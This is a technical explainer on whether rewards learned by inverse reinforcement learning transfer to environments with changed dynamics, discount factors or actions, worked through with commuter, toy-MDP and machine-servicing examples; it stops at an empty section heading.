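# Transferring learned rewards to environments with different dynamics or actions

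## Rewards, environments and what it means for a reward to transfer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour and expresses it as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent can do or bring about. People often want to use that function somewhere else. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of engineers who record drivers on a closed test track and need a car that can handle city streets. The track is the source environment, where the behaviour was observed, and the streets are the target environment, where the learned reward will be used to choose behaviour. Several reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour, so one that fits the source perfectly may still lead to bad choices in the target. This raises the questions of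 when a reward learned in one environment picks out good behaviour in another, and how someone who must learn or rely on such a reward can find out before the move.

### A commute as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with connections that may go wrong. We can turn that choice into a small MDP by adding some invented numbers.

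The *states* are the situations the commuter can be in: at the home station, at the junction on time, at the junction late, or at the office. The *actions* are the options in each state. At home the commuter can board the direct train or the connecting train, and at the junction the commuter can only board the next train. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of reaching each next state after taking a given action in a given state. Suppose that boarding the connecting train at home leads to the junction on time with probability 0.9 and late with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the commuter got there.

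The *reward* here is minus the minutes spent. The direct train takes 50 minutes, so its reward is −50. The first leg of the connecting route has a reward of −20, and the second leg has a reward of −20 if the commuter is on time or −50 if the commuter is late and must wait half an hour. At the office nothing more happens and the reward is zero. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. This example uses γ = 0.95 and counts each leg of the journey as one step.

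A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* from a state s is the discounted reward it collects on average from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q is −50 for the direct train and −20 + 0.95 × (0.9 × −20 + 0.1 × −50) = −41.85 for the connecting train, so the best policy takes the connecting train.

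Papers differ over what a reward may depend on: the state alone, the state and action, or the state, action and next state. Within one environment, the last two are equivalent because one can average the reward over the next states. Skalse and Abate point out that the averaged reward is equivalent only under the dynamics used to compute it. Suppose a modeller treats the connecting route as a single action that takes 40 minutes if the connection holds and 70 if it doesn't, and records the average reward as −43. If the trains become less punctual and the connection holds only half the time, the correct average is −55, but the stored −43 still reflects their earlier punctuality.

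### Why researchers wanted a reward and not a copied policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to help machines learn skills from people who already had them, and to help scientists find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They argued that a reward defines a task more briefly than a policy does, and that it holds up better and carries over more easily when circumstances change, a passage that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes.

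The alternative is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. For the commuter, that policy is "take the connecting train". If the connection now holds only half the time, the connecting route is worth −20 + 0.95 × (0.5 × −20 + 0.5 × −50) = −53.25. This is worse than the direct train's −50, but the copied policy still takes it. The commuter's dislike of long journeys hasn't changed, so anyone who has that reward can redo the calculation and take the direct train. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out more generally that even a change in how noisy the dynamics are can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward stays the same. If the new environment has extra states, they expect that the reward will only need to be extended to cover them.

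Economists had met the same problem in forecasting. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects IRL to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic models. Lucas observed that people's best decision rules change when a government changes its policy, so a model built from the old rules mispredicts behaviour under the new policy. Cao and colleagues argue that forecasting behaviour in a changed environment may require the specific rewards that people face, not just a reward that reproduces their present behaviour.

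Ng and Russell's argument is about the actual reward of the demonstrator (the person or agent under observation). An IRL algorithm returns a reward that fits the data, which may be a different one. In the newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) word the claim with some care, writing that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it came from, whereas a reward can "in principle" transfer.

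### Strictly optimal and soft-optimal demonstrators

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions given a reward. Ng and Russell assumed *strictly optimal* behaviour, in which the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q in every state. Typically only one action per state qualifies, and Cao and colleagues note that the choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. For example, the commuter takes the connecting train every day whether it is better by eight minutes or by eight seconds.

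Much of the later theory assumes *soft-optimal* behaviour instead. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t, a_t) + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

Here 𝓗 is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely, and λ > 0 sets how much the bonus counts. The best policy for this objective has an exact form, the softmax:

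$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(Q(s,b)/\lambda\big)}$$

The Q in this formula includes the entropy bonuses that the agent will collect later. The commute has no later bonuses because the only real choice comes at home, so the earlier figures of −41.85 and −50 still apply. With λ = 5, the odds in favour of the connecting train are exp(8.15/5), or about 5.1 to 1, so the commuter takes it on 84% of days and the direct train on 16%. At λ = 20 the split is 60% to 40%, and at λ = 1 the commuter takes the direct train about three times in ten thousand. As λ approaches zero, the behaviour approaches strict optimality.

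This model is attractive for IRL because an observer can use choice frequencies to infer how much better one option is than another. An observer who knows that λ is 5 and sees the commuter take the connecting train on 84% of days can calculate that it is better by about 8 discounted minutes. If the commuter were strictly optimal, the observer would learn only which train is better.

A similar model, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, applies the softmax to the ordinary Q, without future bonuses. The two models agree on the commute as described, but they differ if later states offer choices. Suppose the junction has two equally quick onward trains. A Boltzmann-rational commuter still takes the connecting route on 84% of days. For a soft-optimal commuter, the choice of trains adds λ times the logarithm of 2, about 3.5, to the value of that route, and the share rises to 91%. Skalse and Abate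 defend the entropy bonus as a rough model of limited rationality. They argue that people with limited powers of calculation tend to avoid plans that one mistake would ruin, but they do not think the bonus describes people accurately. Behavioural research suggests that people discount the future hyperbolically, rather than by a constant factor per step as in the standard models, and that they often care about risk as well as averages.

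### Transfer loss

When the true reward is known, Arora and Doshi conclude that one should judge a learned reward by the difference in value between the policies the two rewards produce, using the true reward to evaluate both. Comparing the reward functions number by number is a poor test. They explain that one can rescale a reward and add a constant to it without changing the optimal policy, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the policies differ is not much better, because one wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task.

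Applied to the target environment, this gives the transfer loss. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one, and π(r̂) for a policy that is optimal for r̂ in the target. Then

$$\text{transfer loss} = \max_{\pi} V_{\text{target}}^{\pi}(r) \;-\; V_{\text{target}}^{\pi(\hat r)}(r)$$

Both terms measure the true reward collected from the target's starting state, or the average over starting states if there are several. The learned reward r̂ affects the difference only by determining which policy is evaluated. If several policies are optimal for r̂, a cautious evaluation uses the one that does worst under the true reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses the same difference but includes the entropy bonus in both values, so each reward has exactly one optimal policy.

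The commute example shows how a wrong reward can be good enough. Suppose an observer has every number right except the reward for boarding the second train late, whose true value is −50. The table gives the outcome in two target environments, one where the connection holds on 50% of days and one where it holds on 60%.

| Reward assigned to boarding late | Route chosen at 50% | Transfer loss | Route chosen at 60% | Transfer loss |
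|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 (true) | direct | 0 | direct | 0 |
| −45 | direct | 0 | connecting | 0.4 |
| −25 | connecting | 3.25 | connecting | 0.4 |

All three rewards make the connecting train the best choice in the source, where the connection holds on 90% of days, so they all fit the behaviour of a strictly optimal commuter. The reward with −45 is wrong, but it causes no loss in the 50% environment. In the 60% environment, the two routes are nearly equal in value, so the same error changes the commuter's choice and causes a small loss. Whether a learned reward is good enough therefore depends on the target or set of targets. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define a learned reward as ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if its transfer loss is at most ε under every one of them. They consider exact transfer unrealistic when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. Villin and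 colleagues likewise score a reward by its worst loss over the environments of interest.

Recovering the true reward is a stricter aim, and it is not always necessary. In *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. However, their guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert acted, so it does not extend to transfer.

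Hao and colleagues give an example in which the reward estimate with the larger error transferred slightly better. They estimated rewards from simulated sepsis treatment and used them under altered patient dynamics, a different discount factor and a different weight on the entropy bonus. In their hardest setting, one estimation method had a mean squared error of 18.6 relative to the true reward and another had 5.6, but the first had a slightly lower loss in the target environment, 0.168 against 0.171. The gap in loss is tiny, but anyone ranking the two methods by reward error would have expected a clear difference in the other direction.

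The right measure depends on what the reward is for. If someone wants a working controller for one known city, a small transfer loss in that city is enough. A scientist who wants to know what an animal or a person values has no particular target environment in mind. Skalse and Abate stress that, for this purpose, the inferred preferences have to match the real ones as faithfully as possible.

### What can change between source and target

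Most of the theory concerns changes in the dynamics. Hao and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues all keep the same states and actions in both environments and alter the transition probabilities. In practice, a robotics lab might change the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, or a driving simulator might change the condition of the road. In the commuter example, the reliability of the connection changed.

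The discount factor can change too, and that alone can change the best policy. With the connection holding half the time and γ = 0.95, the direct train was better, with an expected return of −50 against −53.25 for the connecting route. If γ drops to 0.8 and the rewards and probabilities stay the same, the connecting route becomes better, at −20 + 0.8 × −35 = −48, because much of its negative reward comes one step later and is discounted more.

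Changing the action set raises a different difficulty, because new actions can involve trade-offs that the demonstrations don't cover. If the railway withdraws the direct train, the old reward can still rank the remaining options. But if a taxi rank opens outside the home station, the commuter has to weigh time against money, and records of choices between two trains at the same fare give no evidence about that trade-off.

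Finally, the agent may start in a different state. Villin and colleagues count the distribution of starting states as part of the dynamics, while other authors list it separately. The starting state matters because a policy can be optimal from one state and still act badly in states it never reaches from there. If someone who has always taken the direct train moves to a flat beside the junction, the record of their old commute contains no choice made there, so a prediction of what they will do has to come entirely from the inferred reward.

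## Finding what behaviour in one environment leaves undetermined

An observer who watches a demonstrator for long enough can learn the policy and the dynamics to any precision by counting how often each action follows each state and where each action leads. Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows both perfectly, along with the discount factor γ and the weight λ on the entropy bonus. They work out exactly which rewards could have produced a given soft-optimal policy. More demonstrations in the same environment cannot shrink this set of *indistinguishable rewards*. A single formula generates the whole set, so we can write down any member and work out what behaviour it would lead to in another environment.

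### One free number per state

Write V(s) for the value of state s to a soft-optimal demonstrator, including the entropy bonuses still to come. Two equations tie it to the reward:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the average uses the environment's dynamics. With V defined this way, the softmax formula shortens to π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives

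$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the equation except V. Any reward that explains the policy must satisfy the equation when V is that reward's value function.

Cao and colleagues prove that the converse also holds. Choose one number v(s) for each state, in any way at all, and define

$$r_v(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

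To check that this reward explains the policy, try v as its value function. Then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), because the two terms in γ cancel. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so

$$\lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big) = v(s) + \lambda \log \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)$$

and v satisfies both equations. No other function does. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives this from the fact that putting two candidate solutions through the equations shrinks the largest gap between them by a factor of γ or more, which is impossible if both are already solutions and differ. So v is the value function for the new reward, and the softmax formula returns exactly the observed policy.

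Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n degrees of freedom in the rewards.

The commute shows how much rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ. With λ = 5, the commuter took the connecting train on 84% of days. If we set v to the commuter's actual values (−40.96 at home, −20 at the junction on time, −50 at the junction late and 0 at the office), the formula returns the true rewards. For the connecting train it gives 5 log 0.836 − 40.96 + 0.95 × 23 = −20. If we set v to zero everywhere, it returns −0.9 for boarding the connecting train, −9.0 for boarding the direct train and 0 for the second leg. Both rewards predict the observed 84%. But when the connection holds only half the time, the true reward predicts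 34%, while the reward built from v = 0 still predicts 84%.

That second prediction would be the same for any change in punctuality. With v = 0 the reward is λ log π, and the soft-optimal policy for λ log π is π under any dynamics. This reward is a cloned policy written as a reward, so it transfers no better than a cloned policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result, that fitting a policy directly by maximum likelihood is equivalent to running a standard IRL method over rewards of the form λ log π. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy IRL methods in effect treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming a short-sighted demonstrator. An algorithm can therefore output a reward without separating what the demonstrator wants from how the old environment worked.

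Kang credits this theorem to earlier work in economics by Magnac and Thesmar, who in 2002 studied *dynamic discrete choice*, models in which the agent optimises strictly but has private, random reasons for liking each action on each occasion. Kang shows that when those reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a soft-optimal agent. The ambiguity is the same whether the commuter takes the direct train on 16% of days out of a taste for variety or for reasons that the observer cannot see.

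If any two rewards in the set have value functions v and v′, and Φ = v − v′, then the second reward equals the first plus γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). This added term is *potential shaping* with Φ as the *potential*, averaged over the next state. If Φ has the same value everywhere, shaping adds one constant to every reward, which changes no choice in a process that never ends. In a task that can end, a bonus on every step would favour longer routes, so *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) requires the potential to be zero on terminal states.

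### Two rewards that agree until an action leads somewhere new

Suppose an agent starts in state S and can choose L, which leads to X, or R, which leads to Y. From X or Y it can only exit, which ends the process. The true reward is 0 for L, 1 for R and 0 for exiting, and γ = 0.9. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the version of the formula for processes of fixed length, in which v must be zero once the process has ended. Here, that leaves v free at three states, S, X and Y. Four rewards are unknown (for L, for R, and for exiting from X and Y), and behaviour gives only one number, the difference between L and R at S.

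Put a potential of 10 on X and 0 everywhere else. Shaping changes the rewards as follows:

- L: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- R: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1
- leaving X: 0 + 0 − 10 = −10
- leaving Y: 0

Choosing L now earns 9 immediately and −10 one step later, so its return is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Choosing R still earns 1. R is better by 1 under both rewards, so a strictly optimal demonstrator always chooses R, and a soft-optimal one with λ = 1 chooses it 73% of the time. No record of behaviour in this environment can therefore distinguish the two rewards.

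If the dynamics change so that L leads to Y, the true reward is still 0 for L and 1 for R. The shaped reward for L is still 9, but the agent no longer passes through X and so never incurs the −10 that cancelled it. An agent that optimises the shaped reward therefore chooses L, at 9, over R, at 1, and loses 1 unit of true reward, the largest possible loss in this example.

Watching a strictly optimal demonstrator make one choice in the changed environment would expose the error, because it would choose R, which it would never do under the shaped reward. A soft-optimal demonstrator with λ = 1 would choose R 73% of the time under the true reward and about 0.03% of the time under the shaped one, so a single choice of R favours the true reward by about 2,200 to 1. Under the true reward it would still choose L 27% of the time, and that choice favours the shaped reward by nearly 4 to 1, so an observer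 who sees L needs to watch a few more choices.

A single strictly optimal choice is still consistent with many wrong rewards. With a potential φ on X, the shaped reward for L is 0.9φ, which exceeds 1 only when φ > 10/9. Seeing R in the changed environment rules out only those potentials, since smaller ones would lead to the right choice there anyway. If Y has a potential too, only the difference between the potentials on X and Y affects the choice. The choice frequencies of a soft-optimal demonstrator would reveal that difference exactly. In general, the number of environments an observer needs depends on the rank condition, which a later section covers.

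### Rewards that depend on the next state

The failure of the shaped reward seems to contradict a well-known theorem. Designers of learning systems often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, and such bonuses can backfire. An agent that earns a bonus for each step towards the goal, with no matching charge for stepping away, can do better by going back and forth than by arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known bugs of this sort to bonuses that did not come from a potential. Their remedy was to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

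$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence where it starts, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. This is true whatever the dynamics are, so the optimal policies stay the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse result that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may make a bad policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

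The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns rewards that can depend on the next state. In the example, shaping gives L a reward of 9 if it leads to X and 0 if it leads to Y. Someone who stores both numbers and then learns that L now leads to Y will use the 0 and choose R. The harm came from storing only the 9. Like the −43 stored for the commuter's connecting route, it is an average under the old dynamics, in which L always led to X.

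Letting the reward depend on the next state is not enough, because the observer still has to learn that reward from behaviour. In the source environment, L never leads to Y, so the demonstrations do not constrain the reward for that transition. The shaped reward assigns it 0, but a learning algorithm could return 9 or 50 and fit the demonstrations just as well. The table gives the returns for four rewards that agree in the source environment.

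| Reward | L and R in the source | L and R when L leads to Y | Choice when L leads to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | R |
| Shaped, with 9 for L regardless of the next state | 0 and 1 | 9 and 1 | L |
| Shaped, with 9 for L to X and 0 for L to Y | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | R |
| True reward, except 50 for L to Y | 0 and 1 | 50 and 1 | L |

Changing the reward of a transition that never happens is an extreme case of *next-state redistribution*, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution and define as any change that preserves the average reward of every action in every state under the observed dynamics. They prove that soft-optimal behaviour determines a next-state reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution, and that the same holds for Boltzmann-rational behaviour. The shaped reward with a single 9 for L combines both changes. Shaping the true reward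 gives 9 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y, and redistribution then raises the unseen 0 to 9, which is the only step that does damage when the dynamics change.

Redistribution can also affect transitions that the observer has seen many times. The connecting route's −43 is the average of a reward of −40 on the 90% of days when the connection holds and −70 on the days when it fails. A commuter who doesn't care about speed when the connection holds but dreads being stranded, with rewards of 0 and −430, has the same average and makes the same choices. The decision at home depends only on the average, so the observer cannot infer from it how bad a missed connection is.

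Suppose L leads to X with probability 0.9 and to Y with probability 0.1, and the two probabilities later become equal. Let x and y be the rewards of those outcomes. The observed behaviour requires 0.9x + 0.1y = 0, but we can still choose any average reward for L after the change. If we choose 0.5x + 0.5y = 4, for instance, solving the two equations gives x = −1 and y = 9. An agent with this reward would then prefer L, at 4, to R, at 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's dynamics change, for any average reward we choose under the new dynamics, some redistribution of reward over next states produces it and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions over next states yield two independent equations.

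Even a tiny change in the dynamics is enough. If the probability of reaching Y rises from 0.10 to 0.11, rewards of −20 for X and 180 for Y average 0 before the change and 2 after it, so the agent again prefers L. Skalse and Abate prove a worst-case version of this result. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They show that if the dynamics differ in even one state, then for any observed behaviour there are two rewards that fit it but whose distance in the target environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

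This theorem shows that some rewards that fit the demonstrations are bad, but not that an algorithm will return one. In the example, it took a reward of 180 to make a one-point change matter, and moderate rewards would have done little harm. But the demonstrations don't rule out extreme rewards, so only the algorithm or assumptions about the form of the reward can keep a learned reward moderate.

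If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible because each action in a given state has only one reward. Potential shaping is still possible in its averaged form. How much harm it does depends on which transitions change, as the next section explains.

A change in the discount factor can lead the agent to the wrong action in either case, because the shaping terms cancel only at the γ used to define them. If the dynamics of the L/R example stay the same but γ falls from 0.9 to 0.7, L is worth 9 − 0.7 × 10 = 2 under the shaped reward and R is worth 1. The agent therefore chooses L, although the true reward favours R by 1 at any discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that a method whose data cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping cannot guarantee the right optimal policy under a new discount factor, except in environments where actions never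 affect the next state.

### What other kinds of data leave open

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the reward is used only in the source environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. So every reward that explains soft-optimal behaviour ranks all policies correctly in the source environment, including those far from optimal.

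Strictly optimal behaviour reveals much less, because it shows which action is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any value function over the states, a reward explains the behaviour equally well if each optimal action's average reward plus the discounted value expected at the next state equals the current state's value, and this sum is lower for every other action. Such a reward has the right optimal policies in the source environment but may rank the other policies wrongly, which matters when a learning algorithm fails to reach the optimum. Even identifying the optimal policies requires the demonstrator to show every optimal action. If actions that the demonstrator never takes might be equally good, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour.

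Soft-optimal behaviour reveals more only because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. If a demonstrator acted at random 10% of the time, whatever the stakes, an observer could not use a mistake's frequency to infer how much reward it loses.

Methods that learn from preferences use people's judgements of which of two stretches of behaviour is better, instead of demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues analyse comparisons of whole trajectories, which run from a starting state to the end, and of *fragments*, which can start anywhere and have any finite length. They consider noiseless judges, who always prefer the higher return, and noisy judges, who follow a softmax and so make more errors when the returns are close. The table summarises their results for unlimited data from one environment. Its last column shows whether the data could rule out the shaped reward for the L/R example, with 9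 for L and −10 for leaving X.

| Data | What stays undetermined | Rules out the shaped reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and next-state redistribution | No |
| Fragments, noisy judge | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Fragments, noiseless judge | Rewards of impossible transitions and the overall scale; in some environments, also any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero | Yes |
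| Whole trajectories, noisy judge | Potential shaping with the same potential on every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions | No |
| Whole trajectories, noiseless judge | At least the same shaping and unreachable transitions, and the overall scale | No |

The rows on behaviour apply when the observer knows the policy in every state. An observer who sees only trajectories also cannot determine the rewards of transitions that the demonstrator can never reach from the starting states.

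Comparisons of whole trajectories fail in the L/R example for the same reason as demonstrations. Each trajectory through X includes both the 9 and the −10, which cancel. A fragment can stop after the first step, so a judge who compares only "take L" with "take R" prefers R under the true reward and L under the shaped one. A noisy judge reveals even more. If the judge compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, the odds of preferring the step are exp(βr), where r is the step's reward and β measures how reliable the judge is. The observer can therefore calculate r from those odds.

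This result depends heavily on how people judge fragments. Skalse and colleagues stress that it needs unlimited data and this exact form of noise. It also assumes that the judge adds up the rewards inside the fragment and ignores what comes next. If someone marks a fragment down because it ends at X, which is a bad place to be, the judgement includes the value of X, and the observer again has to separate immediate reward from future value. Even perfect judgements of fragments leave the reward for L leading to Y unknown, if that reward can differ from the reward for L leading to X, because no fragment in the source can contain L leading to Y.

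Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories reveal only their order, which can lead to errors even in the original environment. Someone who ranks a 40-minute journey above a 50-minute one, and a 50-minute one above a 70-minute one, has not indicated whether they would give up a certain 50-minute journey for a 90% chance of 40 minutes and a 10% chance of 70. Choosing a policy in an uncertain environment means choosing between gambles like this. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles over trajectories would determine the reward up to its overall scale, potential shaping with equal potentials on the starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions.

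All these results assume that the observer has the right model of the demonstrator or judge. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who correctly assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour but has the wrong temperature, the counterpart of λ, still recovers the correct ranking of policies in the source environment. They prove that this is the only error about the demonstrator for which that guarantee holds.

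Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of data together reveal strictly more about the reward than either alone when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. However, they find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, and they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

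## Checking a change in dynamics

An observer with data from only one environment cannot narrow down the set of rewards it can't tell apart, but can check whether the differences between those rewards matter in a particular target environment. The check needs only the dynamics and discount factors of the two environments, so the observer can do it before anyone collects a demonstration. It applies to soft-optimal behaviour and to rewards that depend on the state and action.

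### The matrix test

Suppose there are n states and the same actions are available in each. For each action a, let P_a be the n × n matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that a leads from s to s′, and let I be the identity matrix. The rewards that fit the observed behaviour differ from the true reward by (I − γP_a)v for each action a, where v is any list of n numbers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat the set of these differences as a linear subspace, the subspace of potential shaping.

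The target has a shaping subspace of its own, built from its dynamics P′_a and discount factor γ′. Two rewards give the same soft-optimal policy in the target exactly when their difference lies in that subspace. So all the indistinguishable rewards agree in the target only if every v has a matching w such that

$$(I - \gamma P_a)\,v = (I - \gamma' P'_a)\,w \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Pick any action as a reference and call it J. The equation for J determines w, because I − γ′P′_J always has an inverse. Now write u for (I − γP_J)v, which can be any list of n numbers. Substituting for v and w turns the other equations into

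$$(I - \gamma P_a)(I - \gamma P_J)^{-1}u = (I - \gamma' P'_a)(I - \gamma' P'_J)^{-1}u$$

This holds for every u only if the matrices on the two sides are equal. The test is therefore to compute

$$M_a = (I - \gamma P_a)(I - \gamma P_J)^{-1}$$

for every action in both environments. If every M_a is the same in both, all the indistinguishable rewards give the same policy in the target. If any M_a differs, some of them give different policies.

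The entry of M_a − I in row s and column s′ is the number of extra discounted visits to s′ that an agent starting from s makes if it always takes J, compared with taking a once and J from then on. So an action's one-step probabilities can change without harm, as long as its lasting effect on where the agent goes, relative to J, stays the same.

It is easy to see that many planned changes fail the test. If J keeps its dynamics and γ stays the same, M_a can match only if P_a also stays the same. The reference action can differ between states, so the test fails whenever every state has an action with unchanged dynamics and any other action's dynamics change. In the commute, the connecting train became less reliable while the direct train and the onward trains stayed the same, so transfer is not guaranteed.

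Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop tests of this kind for two or more sources. Their intuition is that a learned reward is safe in the target if watching the demonstrator there would not rule out any of the rewards that fit the demonstrations already seen.

Economists face the same question when they predict how people would respond to a new policy, a prediction they call a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that data may determine a counterfactual even when they don't determine the payoffs behind it. Their models with Gumbel-distributed reasons predict the same choices as soft-optimality, so the condition takes the same form. Data from one environment determine the choice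 probabilities under new transition probabilities, whatever the payoffs, only if the matrices M_a stay the same.

### A machine that wears out

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn each week, and its owner can service it or skip the service. In the source environment, whatever the machine's present condition, skipping leaves it worn the next week with probability 0.5 and servicing always leaves it sound. The owner loses 10 each week the machine is worn and 3 each time it is serviced, with γ = 0.8 and λ = 1. Skipping once adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 discounted worn weeks, a loss of 4. Servicing is therefore better by 1, and the owner services the machine in 73% of weeks.

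With skipping as the reference action and the sound state listed first, the matrix for servicing is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ -0.4 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting I leaves 0.4 in both rows of the second column, which is the 0.4 extra worn weeks.

An observer of this owner cannot tell how bad a worn week is. If a worn week lowers the reward by w and a service lowers it by c, servicing is better by 0.4w − c, so every pair with 0.4w − c = 1 fits the behaviour equally well. The true pair is w = 10 and c = 3. Another is w = 0 and c = −1, which describes an owner who doesn't mind wear but enjoys servicing. The only other rewards that fit equally well are these with a constant added everywhere.

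In each target below, skipping one service adds k discounted worn weeks, so servicing is better by kw − c, which equals 1 + (k − 0.4)w. The unknown w drops out only if k is still 0.4.

| Environment | Chance of wear after skipping | Chance of wear after servicing | k | Weeks serviced if w = 10, c = 3 | Weeks serviced if w = 0, c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 0% | 0.4 | 73% | 73% |
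| Servicing half as effective | 50% | 25% | 0.2 | 27% | 73% |
| Source dynamics, γ = 0.9 | 50% | 0% | 0.45 | 82% | 73% |
| Wear more persistent, servicing less effective | 40% if sound, 90% if worn | 10% if sound, 60% if worn | 0.4 | 73% | 73% |

Where servicing is half as effective, a planner using the reward with w = 0 would service the machine every week. This policy loses 1 a week under the true reward, and the transfer loss is 5.

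The environment in the last row passes the test although every probability in it has changed. Servicing lowers the chance of wear next week by 30 percentage points here instead of 50, but a worn machine is more likely to stay worn, so preventing wear once also prevents some later wear. The two changes offset each other exactly because 0.8 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.4.

Economists often simplify a model by setting the payoff of one action to zero in every state, and this shortcut also gives the reward with w = 0. If skipping is worth zero whether the machine is sound or worn, then w must be 0 and servicing must be worth +1. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, warns that this kind of normalisation is not harmless in dynamic models, because the predicted effect of new transition probabilities or a new discount factor depends on the baseline payoffs.

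The owner's behaviour in the last row is the same as in the source because the set of indistinguishable rewards always contains λ log π, the cloned policy written as a reward. If all the rewards in the set agree in the target, they must agree on the observed policy π. So for a soft-optimal agent with the same λ, the test passes only when behaviour stays the same, and a cloned policy would then do just as well. To do better than a cloned policy after observing a single environment, the observer has to assume something about the reward.

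### Theorems about new dynamics and discount factors

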